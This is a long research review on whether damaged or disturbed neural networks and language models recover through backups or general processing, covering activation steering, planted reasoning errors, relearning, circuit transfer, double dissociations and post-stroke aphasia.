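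None of these three studies removes a part that specialises in a task such as addition and then measures how much of the lost performance returns when the model writes out its steps. Even if all of it returned, the model might only have bypassed the missing part. Researchers could check this by asking for a direct answer again afterwards, since a model that still fails without written steps hasn't regained the lost function. They could also change an intermediate result in the written steps. If the final answer changes to match, the model is relying on those steps.

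### Returning to the topic while a disturbance continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) kept an internal disturbance on, so models could not recover just because it faded. They asked models to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them by adding a direction for an unrelated idea, such as body positions, to the residual stream at every token. They adjusted the steering strength until the models' first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

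Sometimes the model wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of nearly 4,900 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 responses. A second language model detected restarts by looking for phrases that marked them, so these rates exclude responses that drifted back to the topic without an explicit correction.

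The model may restart because it detects interference with its internal activity or, more simply, because the text it has just written is off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. When it restarted, its answer improved about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. So the model can recognize off-topic text without detecting interference, and continued steering makes it worse at both recognizing and correcting the problem.

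They also tested whether on-topic text is enough to keep a steered model on topic.

| What the steered model continues from | Relevance of its continuation |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that resists the steering. Part of it may also be a selection effect, because McKenzie and colleagues used only episodes in which the model's later attempt was already better than its first.

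McKenzie and colleagues found 26 internal directions whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses, while removing similar random directions caused no reduction. Removing the same 26 also cut successful corrections by 30–45% on new prompts from five other subject areas. They therefore seem more like a general aid to self-correction than a backup for one subject, although most corrections didn't depend on them.

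### Correcting an error in the text

Researchers can also leave the network intact and plant a mistake in its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted wrong calculations, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models corrected their reasoning less than 6% of the time. But in 55–78% of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong answer and they still gave the right final answer. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in its final answer in 20.1%. On harder problems, it corrected the error in its reasoning in 81.9% of cases.

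The silent cases might not be corrections, because the models could have memorised the answers, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Both explanations are less likely because Phan and colleagues found the same pattern with new, unpublished problems, and when they hid the question so that the models had only the faulty reasoning. However, the text "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the 3 and the 4, so a model could redo the sum without first detecting the error.

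Models rarely recover from their own mistakes in this way. In Phan and colleagues' data, when a model's ordinary reasoning went wrong, its final answer was right at most about 11% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise found no silent corrections in ordinary output, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. This difference from planted errors is to be expected, because models tend to make their own errors on problems they find hard, while a planted error can appear in an easy one.

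A right answer after a planted error may also mean that the model never used the reasoning, in which case the error didn't affect the answer and the model didn't recover from it. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven models and found that the written reasoning didn't determine the answer in roughly a fifth of trials.

The effect of a planted error depends on the model and the task. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, but had no effect on the very large Qwen3-235B-A22B. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models trained to reason at length recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks where step-by-step work helps, but less often on a logic benchmark that depends more on recognising patterns.

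Finding the error is only part of the difficulty. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) concludes that four open models fail mainly because they don't notice their errors. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the experimenters showed them where the error was.

All of these models were intact. A damaged model has to find and correct its errors using the damaged network, and the gap between 95% and 50% in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can be much harder.

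### Relearning in small networks

A damaged network may regain a skill through retraining by building on what survived or by learning it again. One way to distinguish these is to compare how fast it relearns with how fast a new network learns:

savings = 1 − (training needed after damage / training needed from scratch).

A damaged network can relearn a skill faster than a new network learns it because its undamaged parts are still trained, so faster relearning doesn't show that the damaged part kept any trace of the skill. A better comparison is with a copy of the damaged network whose damaged part has been reset to random weights. In an invented example, a new network needs 200 passes through the training examples and the damaged one needs 20, a saving of 90%. If the reset copy needs 25, nearly all of that saving comes from the undamaged parts.

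Another test is whether abilities return without being practised. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) describes a patient, EE, who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a head injury. EE practised 12 words with irregular spellings, such as "bough", and went from reading four correctly to reading all 12. He also went from one to seven on 12 similar words that he hadn't practised. This second improvement is surprising because learning what one word means shouldn't reveal what another means.

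Plaut reproduced this effect in a small network that turned the spellings of 40 short words into patterns representing their meanings. One set of connections handled the spelling, and another refined a rough meaning into the exact one. He removed connections from one set or the other until the network could read only about 20% of the words, then retrained it on half the words.

| Connections damaged | Training needed to get over 90% of practised words right | Accuracy on unpractised words |
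|---|---|---|
| Refining the meaning | Under 20 passes | Rose from 20% to 68% |
| Handling the spelling | Over 40 passes | No improvement |

Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar refinement, so relearning "dog" can help with "cat". Similar spelling does not help in this way, because words such as "cat" and "cot" look alike but mean different things. Recovery therefore depended on what the damaged connections did, as well as on how many were missing. In a second simulation, practising words with unusual meanings for their category helped the unpractised words more than practising typical ones did. In a longer article, also called *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1996) developed this work towards a theory of rehabilitation.

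The unpractised words may have returned because traces of them had survived. Or, if similar words need similar processing, a network might improve on them even if it had never learned them before. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* tests these explanations by checking whether retraining moves the weights back towards their values before the damage. In networks with a hidden layer (units between the input and the output), unpractised items recovered even when the network couldn't have worked them out from the practised ones, and they recovered more when the weights moved further back. These results are much better evidence for surviving traces than the speed of recovery alone.

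Connections that an experimenter has deleted can't return to their old values, so other connections have to take over at least some of their work. *Rehabilitation of brain damage* (1999), a review of human patients, proposes that circuits with a small loss of connections tend to recover by themselves, while a major loss is permanent and the patient has to compensate in some other way. A language model compensates in this sense when it writes out the steps of a sum it can no longer do directly.

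Retraining can also make modules harder to identify. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged reading network to see whether changes during recovery could help explain patients' selective reading problems. If so, a double dissociation measured after retraining may partly reflect how the network relearned rather than how it was organised before the damage.

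### Retraining language models

Retraining can restore a language model's lost skill in a different part of the network. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) studied models trained to pick out the names of things such as people and places. The experimenters removed neurons that represented particular concepts and then retrained the models, which regained their performance. Concepts that had been in later layers reappeared in earlier ones, and the neurons that came to represent them often held a mixture of old and new concepts.

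Neurons that take over a function after retraining may not have been backups before it. To measure retraining's contribution, researchers need to test the model both right after the removal and after retraining.

Researchers studying relearning also need to know what the damage removed. Wang and Bagci compared the pruning methods Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and SparseGPT, which adjusts them to compensate for the deleted ones. Abilities failed in much the same order under both methods as under random damage, so this quick adjustment didn't change which abilities were most at risk. Under every kind of damage, facts with rare answers tended to disappear before facts with common ones. Researchers who test only facts with common answers could therefore credit retraining with restoring knowledge the model never lost.

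A model can learn to sound as if it is correcting itself without getting better at doing so. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a writer goes off topic, admits the mistake and returns to the question. Under steering, the retrained model restarted its answer more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The training didn't include steering, so the model never practised correcting itself while disturbed.

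Disturbing a network during training may work better. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a transformer that works through a problem in repeated internal steps. During training, the experimenters occasionally replaced some of its intermediate values with wrong ones, so it had to learn to find and correct them. As with He and Wu's two-route models, the training included the damage, so the network's success is weak evidence of how well an ordinary language model would work after losing a part for the first time.

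## What do corrupted and unfamiliar inputs reveal?

Removing a part of a network tests whether other parts can supply what is missing, while changing the input leaves every part intact and tests whether their procedure still gives the right answer. A backup that uses the same procedure as the original part can compensate for its loss, but it will make the same mistake on inputs where that procedure fails.

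Success on unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily show general processing. Networks often succeed because the altered input still contains the answer several times over, or because their existing procedure works on more inputs than researchers expected.

### Sequences with wrong numbers

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers, one with four layers and one with ten, to continue number sequences. Both models have attention heads but no MLPs. Some sequences rise or fall by a fixed step, some alternate between a step up and a step down, and some rise by a step that grows by one each time.

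Every training sequence was correct. In testing, Garg and Beck replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong numbers, and checked whether the model still predicted the next number in the original sequence. They call this ability context restoration. The ten-layer model was right 95% of the time when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, 67% when they replaced 30%, and 23% when they replaced half.

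Suppose the sequence is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and the 6 becomes a 0. The model could still reach 14 in at least three ways:

- It could look only at the 10 and the 12, so the 0 never matters.
- It could take the most common step between neighbours, which is 2, because the steps are now 2, −4, 8, 2 and 2.
- It could work out that the 0 should be a 6 and then continue the corrected sequence.

Only the last of these restores anything. The first two work because the rule appears repeatedly in the sequence, so their success may come from redundancy in the input rather than problem-solving by the model.

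The test also makes shortcuts easy. Garg and Beck never altered the last number, so in a sequence with a fixed step the model only has to find the step. When they used wrong numbers from within the sequence's range, they put the same one in every altered position, and a repeated number is easy to spot in a sequence that should only rise.

The failures are more informative. The ten-layer model's accuracy fell to one half when about 40% of the numbers were wrong. In a sequence of 40 numbers, that leaves about 14 pairs of correct neighbours on average, and if the sequence has a fixed step, any one of those pairs reveals it. A process that could search the remaining numbers for a rule should have done much better. The model seems more likely to be using a fairly rigid method that works while enough of the input is intact.

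### Following the wrong numbers through the layers

Garg and Beck ran the model on an altered sequence and patched in activity from the correct sequence, one layer at a time, to see where the wrong numbers mattered. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching an altered position changed the correct number's logit about 20 times as much as patching an unaltered one. A few layers later, patching the unaltered positions had the larger effect. By the last layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. They found a similar shift in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

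We would expect much the same pattern without any repair, although they describe it as a two-phase repair process. In the first layer, the unaltered positions still have similar activity in both runs, so swapping it has little effect. In the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction. Information therefore has to travel from the altered positions to the final one, whether the model is right or wrong. The measure also counts changes to the logit in either direction, so a large effect isn't necessarily helpful.

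Garg and Beck also tested whether particular attention heads do the repairing. They made heads in one layer attend equally to every position so far, which stops the heads from selecting particular positions. The table shows the results of doing this to all eight heads in a layer, averaged over the ten layers.

| Numbers replaced with zero | Accuracy, all heads normal | Accuracy, one layer's heads disabled |
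|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

No single layer seems to be essential. If disabling one of them had destroyed the ability, the average in the top row would have fallen to about 85%. Nine layers were still working normally in every test, so the heads in different layers may duplicate one another, or later heads may compensate as they did in *The Hydra Effect*. Training might have encouraged either, because although the sequences were clean, Garg and Beck used dropout, so the models were trained with some of their internal activity missing.

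### Predicting failure, and training against it

Garg and Beck gave the five pretrained models science questions, common-sense questions and passages to search for an answer. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled their letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Here too the input often contained more than the model needed. One science question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs his hands. With half of the question replaced, it begins "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", but the four possible answers, including "dry palms" and "wet palms", are unchanged, so a reader could probably still choose the right one.

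A simple classifier could predict many of the failures from the model's activity after its first layer, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Part of that score probably reflects how badly the input was damaged, because it pools light and heavy corruption. When Garg and Beck compared only inputs with the same amount of corruption in the small models, the similarity between a model's activity on the altered and original sequences still predicted success, with an ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. That measure isn't useful in practice because it requires the original input.

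Fine-tuning made the ten-layer model much more tolerant of wrong numbers in its input. After training on sequences with half of their numbers set to zero, it could get half of its answers right with 90% of the numbers wrong, compared with 40% of the numbers wrong before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. Training with 90% of the numbers set to zero reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 60%.

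The retrained model may have learned a more flexible method. With 90% of the numbers wrong, a sequence of 40 has only four intact numbers, and the chance that any two of them are neighbours is only about one in five. The model would usually have to work out the step from numbers further apart. If 12,787 appears four places before 12,667, for example, the step is −120 ÷ 4 = −30. But longer sequences have more intact neighbours, so the average result doesn't show that the model can use numbers that are further apart. Even if it can, it learned to do so by training on damaged sequences, and the method may be useless for anything else.

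### When both names repeat

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small's name circuit suppresses the repeated name and outputs the other one. If so, it should fail when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by adding "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence. In a longer version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary appeared three times and John twice. This procedure gives no clear answer for the first version, and for the second it should suppress Mary and answer "John".

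| Times "Mary" appears | Lead of "Mary", full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on the new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model still preferred "Mary", but the odds in her favour fell from about 33 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

The original circuit did better on the new sentences than the whole model did, but this was a side effect of the test. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on every connection outside it with an average. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from John's second appearance, not Mary's. The averaging therefore removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated too, which left "John" as the only name for the circuit to suppress.

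Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit on each kind of new sentence. They found the same 26 heads and no others. The only additions were ten connections from the second appearance of "Mary" and, in the longer sentences, ten more from the third. These connections lower the lead of "Mary" because they make the circuit suppress that name as well.

So GPT-2 small kept using nearly the same method when it ran into trouble, and didn't add a second one. The same heads did nearly the same jobs with more input, and the answer got worse. It was still right, partly because two of the heads that control suppression still attended mostly to John's second appearance, for reasons that Nainani and colleagues didn't identify. An earlier head attends most to whichever name comes first, and the model did better when that name was Mary. These look like features of the old method that happened to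 help. However, the new circuits account for only a little over three quarters of the full model's lead, so other heads may have contributed in ways that the search missed.

### Circuits that only look different

Nainani and colleagues found almost the same circuit on new inputs. Finding a different one would not necessarily have meant that new parts had taken over, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a simple copying task in five models. After "A B C D … A B C", for instance, the model should output "D". They searched for circuits using common words, rare words and two groups in between, and repeated each search three times.

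The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections. But each circuit also worked on the other words, and the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches with equally common words also produced different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, small chance differences determine which ones the search keeps.

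A circuit comparison that never detects real differences would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference in those models.

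*Certified Circuits* (2026) argues that a circuit that changes when researchers edit the dataset used to find it can't be expected to work on new kinds of data. But the copying circuits changed from one search to the next and still transferred well, so an unstable search result doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism is unstable.

A circuit can also fail on new inputs because it was unfaithful to the model even on the inputs used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures transfer by subtracting a circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from its faithfulness on the prompts used to find it. With ordinary attribution patching, 17 of 59 circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 even on their own prompts, so we can learn little about them from this difference. But better faithfulness doesn't always mean better results on new inputs. *Are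 We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and found that the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on new examples. In one set of comparisons where this happened, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

When the rule of a familiar task changes, the old procedure gives the wrong answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models sums that were all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The models could follow the examples and answer 7, or follow ordinary arithmetic and answer 6. All six models learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and the best were almost perfect after eight examples.

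Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, does this. They propose the following steps:

1. Early layers work out the ordinary sum, so after "1+1=" the model expects 2.
2. The next token is 3, and one group of heads records the mismatch at that position.
3. When the model reaches "3+3=", a second group of six heads retrieves this information and shifts the answer up by one.

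To test the last step, researchers replaced the output of the six heads with their output on ordinary sums. The model had been following the new rule 86% of the time. After the replacement, it never followed the new rule and gave the ordinary answer to every sum. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference. The model had therefore still been doing ordinary addition and then correcting the result.

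These six heads are a good candidate for general processing because they also help with other tasks. Ye and colleagues found that replacing the heads' output made the model worse at multiple-choice questions where the correct letter is shifted by one, a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. The model kept some of its ability on the first two, so other parts must also help. But all these tasks involve shifting an answer, so the heads may be general only across tasks of that kind.

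Addition in base 8 shows how limited the correction can be. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, because the last digit carries at eight. A model can get this right by adding 2 to the base-10 answer, but it must also distinguish sums that need this change from those that don't, such as 60 + 16, which is 76 in both systems. The model kept the base-10 answer in 93 of 100 sums that needed no adjustment. It adjusted the answer correctly in only 14 of 100 sums where one digit needed changing, and in 16 of 100 where both did. Its correct answers in base 8 therefore don't show that it had learned to count in eights.

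Other tests find that new rules are hard to follow. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave contrary-to-fact rules to two models trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the smaller. The larger model has only 7 billion parameters, but *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that six much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also far from perfect at working out the consequences of changed premises. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These scores are for whole answers, so they can't show whether a model used an old procedure instead of the new rule or couldn't work out what followed from the new rule.

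### New combinations of known skills

A network might also handle a new problem by combining skills it already has. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied this in *Assign and Add*, using a two-layer transformer that does addition modulo 59. Some sums use variables, so given "b=17" and "b+19", the model should answer 36.

The training data left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, whether written directly or as variables. Certain variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign. The trained model got 99.4% of the missing pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in a new position.

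It did this by connecting two specialised processes. Attention looks up the number that belongs to each variable, and a single MLP adds the two numbers. The MLP receives almost the same input whether the prompt contains numbers or variables, so it doesn't need a separate way to handle variables. This is real generalisation to new problems, but neither process has to be general, because the lookup only has to deliver numbers in the form that the MLP already uses.

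The model also had to see at least about a quarter of the possible pairs during training, and its training data had to include at least one sum with two variables for every five with none. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly concludes that a model needs both to know each skill and to see the skills combined. When the experimenters removed one operation from the combined problems used in reinforcement learning, the model got worse at longer problems that needed that operation. Adding back simple combinations that included it largely fixed this.

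Models can solve some problems harder than those they trained on. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training transferred weakly to harder tasks that required a skill the model hadn't practised. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that open models were typically poor at combining skills they had seen only in the prompt, partly because they struggled to recognise which skills to combine.

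This matters for damaged networks. Even if every skill needed for a workaround survives, the network may never have practised using those skills together.

### Contamination, similarity and difficulty

A score on an unfamiliar task can overstate or understate how general a network's processing is. If the task was in the training data, memory can look like general processing. The developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to guess whether it included the task. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tried to reduce this risk by using five obscure programming languages. By their count, GitHub has from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many projects in Python as in each of these languages.

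Five models attempted the same 80 problems in each language. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages.

A task can also be new but look familiar. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In their own study of five languages that look nothing like Python, three examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. Knowledge of Python may have helped the models with Pyth, so success with Pyth is weaker evidence of how they handle something unfamiliar. Similarity can also cause errors, as it probably does when a sum in base 8 looks like one in base 10.

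Difficulty is the hardest of these to rule out, because an unfamiliar version of a task is often harder too. A dispute about analogies shows this. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023, *Response* used modified versions of such problems to challenge claims that GPT-3 could reason by analogy. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on problems that combined a shuffled alphabet with larger jumps through it. But *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) found that GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could run code to count positions in the alphabet, so much of its trouble had apparently been with counting.

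Researchers can separately test the difficulty that an unfamiliar input adds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could name the next or previous letter in each shuffled alphabet, and also gave the analogy problems to people. If a model can't name the next letter, its failure on an analogy problem using that alphabet is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy.

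The obscure programming languages have the same problem, because they were designed to be awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reused the 80 problems in four of the languages, but let the models edit files, run their programs and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The earlier scores greatly understated what such models could do with an unfamiliar language.

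The two models often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When the experimenters banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. This is an unusually clear case of a model using one skill to compensate for another it lacks, although it depended on outside tools and no part of the model had failed.

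A description of the workaround wasn't enough to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems on its own and still solved 12 after reading the description. With a library of Python helper code as well, it solved 64.

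## Which experiments would separate modular from general processing?

The most direct experiment would remove a specialised part and a suspected general channel, first separately and then together. If removing the channel harms performance much more once the specialised part is gone, and this holds for many different specialised parts, general processing is probably compensating. Selective damage, the usual evidence for modules, shows that parts contribute to different tasks, but not what makes up for a missing part.

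### What selective damage can prove

In a single dissociation, damage to one part impairs task 1 but not task 2. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because task 1 may just be harder. For example, if a damaged network gets worse at long division but not at single-digit addition, the damaged part might have helped with both, and addition might be easy enough to do without it.

In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to a second part does the reverse. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, because the harder task should suffer more in both cases. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955.

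A double dissociation can also separate a general system from a specialised one. In *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*, MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) studied 19 volunteers with old brain lesions but no aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with more damage to the multiple-demand network needed more acoustic detail to make out the words in distorted speech. Damage to the language network didn't have this effect.

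The language network mattered for a different task. After hearing a sentence that uses the rarer meaning of a word, such as the "bark" of a tree, people are more likely to think of that meaning later. This effect was weaker in people with more damage to the language network, but damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference. Only 17 people provided data for comparing the two tasks, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

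### Double dissociations without modules

Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) is the standard objection to inferring modules from such results. He trained a network to produce a word's meaning from its spelling. Its feed-forward connections carried information from spelling towards meaning, and its recurrent connections fed information back so that the network could refine its answer. *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to an article on developmental disorders, explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

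Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damaging the recurrent connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but a neuropsychologist who saw only the effects of the damage might conclude that it had a separate module for each kind.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The network reads a word correctly if its connections supply at least 7 units of support.

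| Damage | Support for an abstract word | Support for a concrete word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Half the feed-forward connections lost | 3 + 3 = 6 (wrong) | 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 (right) |
| Half the recurrent connections lost | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 (right) | 3 + 3 = 6 (wrong) |

Here the threshold turns a moderate difference in how much each task relies on each set of connections into a clean double dissociation. Plaut's result shows that a double dissociation can arise even when a network's parts aren't dedicated to the categories the experimenter chose. It doesn't show that one can arise in a network whose parts are all alike, because the two sets of connections do have different functions. The threshold's effect is a good reason to report how much each lesion harms each task, instead of only whether the harm is significant. A set of connections that matters twice as much for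 one task as for another is a much weaker candidate for a module than the language neurons identified by Han and colleagues, which mattered 44 times as much for language as for other domains.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. As an invented example, suppose researchers damage such a network at random 1,000 times, and the drop on task 1 minus the drop on task 2 follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points. In about 23 of the damaged networks, the score on task 1 will drop over 16 points more than the score on task 2, and about 23 will show the reverse. If the researchers published only one case of each kind, they would seem to have found two modules.

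This is a serious problem for studies of single patients, because nobody can repeat a patient's stroke. It is easier to avoid in artificial networks, where researchers can choose a lesion using one set of prompts, test it on others, and check other models. Han and colleagues found that the pattern of damage across all their pairs of tasks was fairly similar in six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 between models, which wouldn't happen if the extreme results were due to chance.

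Researchers drew different lessons from these networks. Chater concluded that double dissociations don't reliably reveal cognitive structure in general, and that each case has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) used models of spelling to argue that data from damaged systems would stay informative even for models without sharp boundaries between modules. These positions are compatible, because the strength of a double dissociation as evidence depends on how well other explanations could account for the same result.

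### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a simulation of a processor that engineers already understand, the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari games console. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these affected only one game because they belong to circuits that do simple operations, such as adding two digits, and that game happened to need an operation in circumstances where the others didn't. A naive researcher might mistake one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor", dedicated to that game.

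The processor does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, but they are specialized by operation, and the experiment looked for specialization by game. The same mismatch could easily occur in a language model. Removing a component that shifts an answer by one might lower the score on one benchmark but not on another, and researchers might wrongly name the component after the benchmark it affected.

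Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Minimal pairs do something similar for language models. Testing many more programs would also help, since a transistor that seems specific to Donkey Kong should turn out to affect other programs that use the same operation.

Removing larger units might also help. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of functions, but they argue that locating a function is not the same as understanding it. That seems right, but researchers can find out whether a backup or a general channel compensates for a loss without fully understanding how either works.

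### Does a general network take over after a stroke?

Many people with aphasia regain some of their language after a stroke. One theory is that general-purpose regions that did little for language before the stroke take over from damaged language areas. The multiple-demand network is the obvious candidate.

Geranmayeh, Chau and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-general subregions of the medial prefrontal cortex contribute to recovery of language*, scanned 27 patients about two weeks and again about four months after a left-hemisphere stroke. They focused on a region in the middle of the frontal lobes that also responds during a task without language, pressing a button for a blue square but not for an orange circle. Patients who activated this region more while describing pictures recovered more of their speech, with a correlation of 0.36 for the early scan and 0.54 for the later one. Activity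 in the region still helped to predict recovery after the researchers accounted for age, lesion size and the initial severity of the language problem.

This fits the takeover theory but doesn't establish it. Speaking is hard for people with aphasia, so the activity may just be this network's usual response to difficulty. Alternatively, the region might help people relearn language without processing it. *Language and language disorders*, a review, describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of multiple-demand cortex helped healthy people learn new vocabulary.

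Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reviewed 25 years of imaging studies and found little evidence for the takeover theory. A meta-analysis by Stefaniak and colleagues, cited in *Resting state correlates of picture description informativeness in left vs. right hemisphere*, also gives it little support, since people with aphasia had less activity than healthy people in some general-purpose regions during language tasks.

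In *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex*, Schneck, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared 70 people with aphasia and 45 without. They tried to control for effort by adjusting the task's difficulty to each person during the scan. Activity in the left posterior temporal cortex, which is part of the language network, was the best predictor of language ability beyond what the damage itself predicted. This area had survived in two patients with similar lesions, but it was strongly active only in the one who scored 7.9 out of 10 on a language test, and not in the one who scored 1.8. The right posterior temporal cortex made a smaller contribution, and there was no sign that the multiple-demand network compensated. But Schneck and colleagues analysed only one stage of each person's recovery, so they couldn't track changes in activity, and they say their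 results don't establish what caused the better outcomes.

An average over patients might also hide a few in whom general processing took over from damaged language areas. *Neuroplasticity mechanisms in post-stroke aphasia* (Billot, 2023) found that people with aphasia, like healthy people, barely used the multiple-demand network to understand language. But the results suggest that using it may help people with extensive damage to language regions and hinder people with little damage. We'd expect this if general processing is a poor substitute for language areas, useful only when few of them survive.

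So the surviving language areas probably handle most language processing after recovery, with the more general multiple-demand network helping when conditions are difficult. The decisive experiment would be to remove the multiple-demand network from people who have recovered and see whether they lose their language again. Researchers can't do that to patients, but they can do the equivalent to an artificial network.

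### Removing a specialised part and a general channel together

In a language model, the specialised set S might be the neurons that matter most for one domain, the general channel G might be the contents of the J-space, and the candidate backup B might be a group of attention heads found by conditional co-ablation.

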